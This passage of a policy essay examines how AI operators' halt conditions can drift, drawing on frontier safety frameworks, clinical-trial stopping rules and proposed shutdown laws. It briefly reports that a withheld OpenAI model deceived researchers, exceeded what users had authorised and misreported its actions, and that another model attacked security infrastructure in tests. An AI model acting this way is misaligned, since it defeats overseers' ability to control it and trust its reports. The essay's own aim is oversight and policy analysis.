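These conditions are better than an unlimited right to revise, mainly because a public acknowledgement leaves a record. The third would prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it would still allow one large cut in safeguards. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still meet that condition. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether the extra risk was meaningful.

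Rivals can also influence decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the framework attaches none of the three conditions to that step. The group's advice isn't binding. The chief executive or a designee can decide without it and accept whatever risk remains, which is much like a standing power to grant waivers, although OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

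The framework's change log describes the clause as an effort to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". That wording makes an exception sound like a clarification of an existing rule, so a log can list a change without making its effect clear.

A company can also cause problems by revising too slowly. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra reached that level first. Staff therefore had to apply the instruction to "halt further development" before OpenAI had written the better rules it planned for that situation.

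### How firmly companies commit to halting

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions such as pausing development. It was also unclear who had the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If the pension fund promised only that it "may consider" suspending its assistant, it could never break that promise, and nobody could show that the promise's meaning had drifted.

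Few companies described anyone independent who could object to a waiver. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted all of the group's best practices would have scored 54%, so better frameworks were possible, though the vague wording and weak oversight may partly reflect how new the field is.

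The scores involve subjective judgments and measure what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. The criteria also build on a proposal that one of the researchers helped write. Anthropic's 34% score was for a policy it has since replaced.

California law may encourage vague commitments, because a company that makes a precise promise is easier to fine than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

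### When companies did stop

Companies have nevertheless stopped work despite the expense and delay. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The two-week pause in training, which OpenAI disclosed on August 18, 2026, was part of the same response. The company said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

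OpenAI also acted before it had proof, restricting work on Astra 25 days before it publicly confirmed the model's Critical level. The burden of proof was therefore the opposite of the one Boisjoly described at NASA.

Anthropic's behaviour did not follow its wording closely. In mid-August, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But by September 2, it had disclosed a temporary pause in some advanced training because of concerns about rogue agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). So a company can drop a general commitment to pause and still pause six months later.

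The clearest halt of a model before release came on September 28, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that it had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks.

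Reports differed on the kind of halt. Gangwar called it a cancellation, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) said the company had chosen not to release the model. The distinction matters because a delayed model, unlike a cancelled one, needs a resumption condition.

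The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over bad test results, but weaker evidence of what it would do under heavy pressure to continue. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. No customers depended on the model it held back, and withdrawing one that millions of people already used would be a harder test. Beaumont also notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies faced new pressure to be accountable for how people can abuse their models. Some of the pressure that week therefore favoured stopping.

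### Whether irreversibility played a part

OpenAI's stated reasons for these halts do not include irreversibility. The training pause followed an actual break-in and a capability finding. According to Axios, Sam Altman explained the pause in terms of capabilities "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

The criterion may have indirectly contributed to the restrictions on Astra, because OpenAI's framework uses "instantaneous or irremediable" harm to help select the capabilities it tracks, including cybersecurity. By August 2026, OpenAI had already made that selection. Staff were asking whether Astra could break into well-defended systems, and nobody had to decide whether the damage could be undone.

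Irreversibility appears to have mattered even less for GPT-6.1 Astra, since the reported tripwire was a comparison with the previous model. The framework's Research Categories include a model's ability and tendency to undermine safeguards, including through deception. Deception can still count against a release, because OpenAI may cite evidence of a model's alignment as one of its safeguards. Unauthorised actions can also do permanent damage, for instance if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, and that may be part of why OpenAI cares about them.

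### What a record would have to show

A revision is easiest to justify when the evidence about danger has changed. OpenAI's release of Astra in September partly meets this standard. The company built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given extremely difficult tasks would attack the surrounding security infrastructure. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. Outsiders can examine this reason for loosening a restriction, but it is not conclusive. Training a model to do better on tests where a problem appeared may leave the cause in place, a general point that Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford made in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

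A change in how much harm a halt would do to people can also justify revising the definition. But an operator that first estimates this harm after a tripwire has gone off has an obvious motive to exaggerate it, so an estimate made before launch is more credible.

A useful record of each amendment would give the old and new wording, the evidence for the change, who approved it, and what the old wording would have required on the day of the change. The last item is the most revealing because, for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, it would have shown whether Claude Opus 4 could have launched on schedule under the old security standard. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakened commitments.

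A log of amendments to the halt definition would not show waivers, reclassified events or higher standards of proof. To find these, an operator would have to record every time it reached a tripwire, including the times it kept operating. Each record should include the staff's first classification of the event, because a later one may reflect the pressure to continue.

The operator could then test whether the meaning of its rule had changed. Suppose the pension fund halted its assistant after nine of its first 12 alarms. Two years later, it gives its current staff the same 12 files, without dates or outcomes, and they would halt in only four cases. The rule's meaning has changed, even if nobody has edited it. Whether this is drift depends on what audits of the original halts found. If eight of the nine involved real faults, the staff have become too tolerant. If only three did, and the staff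 would still halt for all three, they have probably learned to recognise false alarms.

A pension fund might have enough alarms with known outcomes to make this comparison, but a company worried about engineered pandemics would not. For such rare harms, a run of safe results is poor evidence that a looser reading is correct, since NASA flew 24 successful shuttle missions before losing *Challenger*. An outside reviewer would have to judge the reasons for each change without knowing how it turned out. OpenAI could make that possible for GPT-6.1 Astra by publishing the two evaluations, the scores it would have accepted, and the date it chose them.

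## Which forms of definition hold under pressure

The pension fund could write its halt condition as "stop if the assistant is causing irreversible harm" or as "stop after five complaints in a month". The first leaves whoever is in charge on the day to decide what it means, while the second settles most of that in advance. Lawyers call the first a *standard* and the second a *rule*. The best-known economic comparison of the two is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

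### Rules and standards

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers decide how fast is too fast before anyone drives, whereas a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because drivers have to guess what a court would think and the court has to work out the answer for each case. People can also check a rule more easily before they act, so they are more likely to follow it.

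Rules therefore save time when the same situation keeps coming up. Suppose the fund would spend 200 staff hours writing a precise rule and one hour applying it to each alarm, compared with 20 hours writing a standard and ten hours applying it to each alarm. Both would take 220 hours in total for 20 alarms, and the rule would take less time for any number above that. For an alarm that might come once a decade, most of the work of writing a rule would be wasted.

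Rules also fit unforeseen cases badly. If the fund's rule counts only complaints about swaps, it won't cover an assistant that starts giving members the wrong retirement age. Kaplow separates this problem from timing, because rules and standards can each be detailed or crude, but nobody can write a detailed rule for a fault they haven't imagined.

In the speeding example, a judge who loses nothing by ruling either way decides what the standard means. An AI operator usually interprets its own halt condition and loses money by stopping, so standards are riskier for halts than in most of the law. Precise limits don't guarantee compliance, though. Airlines give pilots exact limits for a stable approach, and crews still continue about 97% of unstable approaches.

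### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers have the most developed method for setting a stopping rule in advance. In a large trial, they compare patients who take a new drug with patients who don't, and check the results several times before the planned end so they can stop early if the drug clearly works or clearly does harm.

Researchers often use a *z-score* to judge whether a difference between the groups is more than luck. It is the difference divided by the random variation they would expect. If the drug does nothing, a single look has a 5% chance of giving a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction. But if researchers take five equally spaced looks and stop the first time the score passes that threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%, because random swings can cross it early even if they would have evened out later.

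The remedy is to set a separate boundary for each look. As lecture notes by Zhang explain, statisticians choose the number of looks and the boundary values beforehand, and the trial stops at the first look where the score reaches its boundary. One popular choice is the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which two American statisticians published in 1979. With five looks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the boundary at look $k$ is

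$$b_k = 2.04\sqrt{5/k}.$$

Suppose a trial has two equal groups and ends after 500 deaths, with the data analyzed after every 100. At each analysis, the z-score is roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of the total deaths so far.

| Deaths so far | Boundary (z-score) | Equivalent p-value | Split that stops the trial | Split needed at a constant 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
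| 100 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 73 to 27 | 60 to 40 |
| 200 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 123 to 77 | 114 to 86 |
| 300 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 173 to 127 | 167 to 133 |
| 400 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 223 to 177 | 220 to 180 |
| 500 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 273 to 227 | 272 to 228 |

(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large at a single look if the drug does nothing.)

This trial stops at any look if one group has had at least 46 more deaths than the other. That difference is extreme after 100 deaths but modest after 500. Looking early raises the required difference only slightly, since a single test at the end would have required 44.

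The Haybittle-Peto boundary is simpler. It originally required a z-score of 3 at every early look and 1.96 at the last, according to course slides from SISCER (2023), a summer institute at the University of Washington.

Researchers can also require less evidence for one kind of stop than for another. *Predicting clinical trial results based on announcements of interim analyses* gives the thresholds for a trial with six early looks at the data. At the first look, the researchers would stop for success only if the p-value was below 0.00025. They needed much less evidence to give up on the treatment, and from the third look on they would do so if the results leaned against it at all.

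An independent monitoring board usually reviews the results. The drug's maker normally does not see them by treatment group until the trial ends, so it can't adjust the boundary to suit them. The board treats the boundary as guidance. It may recommend continuing after the results have crossed it, for instance because the long-term side effects are still unclear, or stopping sooner because of an unexpected side effect or news from another trial. The sponsor usually makes the final decision. The board should not make success easier to declare once it has seen the results, because that would bring back the extra false alarms.

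SISCER's slides include the case of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs in 1989, after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so a tripwire that measured heartbeats would have missed the harm.

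### What AI deployments lack

If a fund tests each week's figures separately at the 5% level, a sound assistant has a 93% chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year. Staff who have seen several false alarms will find it easier to explain away a real one.

But the fund can't copy a trial's boundary unchanged. Unlike a trial, the fund has no comparison group, so it doesn't know how many members would have chosen the lump sum without the assistant. It could find out only by withholding the assistant from a random group. A trial also has a planned end and tests the same drug throughout, while an assistant may run for years and its developer may change the underlying model in that time. Trials often count deaths, which leave little room for argument, but people can disagree about whether an answer misled anyone.

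The O'Brien-Fleming boundary would also be the wrong shape for a halt, because it requires the strongest evidence at the start. That makes sense when stopping early would leave doctors unsure whether a drug works. A fund's halt should require the least evidence at the start, when the fund knows least about the assistant and the first members can still cancel.

The preparation is the part worth copying. Before any figures arrive, the fund can decide how often to check them, calculate how many false alarms and missed faults each threshold would produce, and choose a threshold. *Frequentist Evaluation of Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Emerson, Kittelson and Gillen, 2005) discusses how to evaluate trial stopping rules by their expected performance.

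### Who may stop a system in law

Few laws give anyone outside the operator a role like the monitoring board's. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found seven with binding stopping requirements: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it.

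Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that a human overseer can interrupt it. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The organisation must also tell the provider and the authorities.

Perez calls this a "self-judging trigger", because the organisation that would lose out by stopping decides whether it has to stop. It also judges the risk using instructions that the provider wrote. National authorities can order risky systems off the market, and the European Commission can do the same for general-purpose models, but no public authority can use the Article 14 stop button. Providers have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, which is longer than the 12 days in which our pension member could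 go back.

The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. They probably wouldn't apply to a pension assistant anyway, because the financial uses the Act lists as high-risk are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

Some Asian laws let the state order a halt. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can order an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", unless the recipient of the order has good cause to refuse. Vietnamese agencies can require a suspension after a serious incident. But Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because so many officials hold it and no institution coordinates them.

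The United States has no AI-specific law for stopping a running system. The Fable 5 directive was an export control measure, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, contains nothing about halting.

Congress is considering several bills, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three of them would let the government block dangerous models and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised,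 would have required outside verifiers to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency shutdown powers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (July 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes.

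California may act sooner. On November 18, the state published recommendations that include emergency shutdown powers and a requirement that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

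| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that meets the bill's definition |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary | Verifiers must refer an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal government | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
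| California's recommendations | State government | "An emergency" |

The SAFE AI Act's wording comes from one of its sponsors, in a release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The final bill may define its terms more closely.

Most of these triggers are standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes California's proposal and the SAFE AI Act for this. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who could use such powers and when. Even with Anthropic's version, which looks more like a rule because it contains numbers, someone would have to predict whether a model is about to cause a billion dollars of damage, and experts could reasonably disagree.

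Anthropic's draft also covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the draft might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is today. A narrow trigger is legitimately meant to protect companies from unexplained orders, but the draft would also protect them from some justified ones.

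None of this wording covers whether people can undo the harm. Several of the triggers depend on the harm being imminent, which is about how soon it will happen, not the restoration window afterwards. A slow, steady fault like the pension assistant's might therefore never qualify as an emergency.

A failed California bill, the PAUSE Act, came closer to a rule. It would have required a companion chatbot to stop talking to a user after a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Operators would have had a trigger they could count and a condition for resuming. But the moderator would have been the operator's own employee or agent.

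### Three halt clauses for the pension assistant

The fund could write its halt condition in any of these ways. The clauses are untested illustrations, and each one suspends only answers about swaps.

1. *Harm clause*: The fund will suspend these answers if they are causing irreversible harm to members.
2. *Count clause*: The fund will suspend these answers once five harmed members have come forward in a calendar month. A harmed member is anyone who signed a swap and reports that the assistant misled them.
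3. *Lag clause*: The fund will suspend these answers on any day when its detection lag, plus the time it needs to reach members, exceeds 20 days.

The lag clause uses 20 days because half of recent signers in the earlier survey had committed some of the money by then. The fund measures its detection lag by timing how long the reviewer takes to find planted mistakes.

If an alarm comes in the busiest week of the tax year, managers who want to keep the assistant running could amend the clause, reclassify the event, grant a waiver or demand more proof.

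The harm clause gives them the most discretion. They can reclassify the harm as reversible by arguing that the fund might one day waive its cancellation deadline. They can also demand more proof, because the clause doesn't set a standard of proof. They would hardly ever need a waiver or an amendment, so outsiders would have nothing to notice. The clause's advantage is that it covers the wrong retirement age and other faults that nobody foresaw.

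The count clause gives managers less discretion because it counts reports, so they can't exclude one by calling it a misunderstanding or waiting for an audit. They can still refuse to log a report or discourage members from making one. Otherwise, they need a waiver or an amendment, and both leave a written record.

The right threshold can be calculated. In the earlier example, the fund had promised to stop after two complaints and was tempted to raise the number to five. Suppose a sound assistant attracts one mistaken complaint a month on average. The fund would halt it at least once in 97% of years with a threshold of two, compared with about 4% with a threshold of five.

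Suppose a faulty assistant misleads four members a day and one in 20 of them reports it promptly. Together with the mistaken reports, that makes an average of seven reports a month. The fund would reach a threshold of two in 99% of months and a threshold of five in 83%, so five may well be the better threshold. Choosing five before launch would have raised no suspicion, but raising the threshold in the busiest week of the year would look like drift even if the arithmetic was right.

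The bigger problem with the count clause is that it is slow. By the fifth report, an average of about 85 members will have signed, and the real number could be much higher because people who are pleased with their lump sum don't complain.

The lag clause can trigger a halt before anyone is harmed, so managers can't avoid the halt by reclassifying a complaint. They would have to tamper with the measurement, grant a waiver, or change 20 days to 40. To tamper with the measurement, they might plant mistakes that are easy to spot, dismiss a missed one as unrealistic, or repeat the survey until it shows a longer restoration window. A more basic limitation is that the clause only tests whether the fund would notice a fault in time, so the fund needs a separate duty to stop once it has found one.

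Because the clauses have different weaknesses, the fund could adopt all three and halt the assistant when any one of them applies. Staff should be able to use the harm clause to stop the assistant when something unexpected happens, but managers should not be able to use it to keep the assistant running after the count or the lag has passed its limit. The fund would still keep most of a standard's flexibility.

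### Features that make drift harder

*An outside holder of the definition* has the most experience behind it. Clinical trials have relied on independent boards for decades, which shows that the arrangement is workable. This record is weaker evidence of how much the boards improve decisions, because researchers can rarely compare similar trials with and without one. For the pension fund, the holder might be a member-elected trustee with no stake in the money the assistant saves. Only the holder could amend the clauses or grant a waiver.

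The holder would also need direct access to members' reports and the reviewer's test results. Bureau of AI likewise argues that a reviewer who sees only what an AI company selects isn't independent. California's governor recently signed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and the other creating a register of AI auditors, so more people may soon be able to do this work.

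The *Challenger* waivers suggest that an expiry date is not enough on its own, because each waiver covered only one flight and renewal still became routine. The fund could require new evidence and a different person's approval for each renewal, and allow no more than two in a row. These rules seem likely to help, but they are untested.

*A public change log* makes drift easier to see but does not prevent it. In 2025, Anthropic published a change that narrowed its security standard. The change drew criticism, but the company still launched its model under the narrower standard. A log is probably most useful when someone reading it has the power to object.

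*A default to stop when data are missing* removes an incentive not to collect them. If the reviewer has run no test for two weeks, the lag clause would treat the limit as exceeded. Buhai's economic model, which predicts that companies will publish less before a major release, gives this default some theoretical support. Engineers use the same idea in trains, whose brakes come on if the air hose between two cars breaks. But none of this evidence comes from AI deployments, and managers would be more likely to drop the rule if it often caused halts because a reviewer was ill. A trained substitute and a few days' grace would prevent most of those halts.

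### Conditions for restarting

A halt condition can also weaken after the system has stopped, when an operator under pressure restarts it before fixing the fault. The law does little to prevent this. Perez found that the AI Kill Switch Act is the only American proposal that would require companies to preserve a model's weights and operating data when they stop it. China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots require providers to keep records after a stop for a major security threat. Such records make it possible to find out what went wrong, but neither measure fully specifies when the system may run again.

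Aviation has a clearer example. The US Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. Before an airline could use the plane, it had to install new flight control software and retrain its pilots, however long that took.

The pension fund could set similar conditions before launch:

1. Staff have found the cause of the fault and corrected it.
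2. The corrected assistant has answered 3,000 new questions about swaps without leaving out the yearly rises.
3. The fund has contacted everyone who signed a swap while the fault was present.
4. The outside holder has checked all this and agreed in writing.

The number 3,000 comes from the fund's earlier limit of one such omission per thousand answers. An assistant with exactly that rate of omissions would have a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 questions without one.

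But the fund might keep testing the same assistant with new questions until it passes. An assistant with a 5% chance of passing each test has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The fund should therefore record every attempt and, after a failure, require a new correction and a longer test.

Contacting affected members before the restart also matters. Once the assistant is running again, the fund is under less pressure, and the staff who would have phoned those members may go back to other work while the cancellation periods run out.

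Finally, the conditions need a review date, because members with a serious illness, who might benefit from swapping, lose useful advice during a halt. If the fund has not met the conditions after, say, 60 days, the outside holder should decide whether to extend the halt or withdraw the answers for good, so that the halt does not become permanent through neglect.
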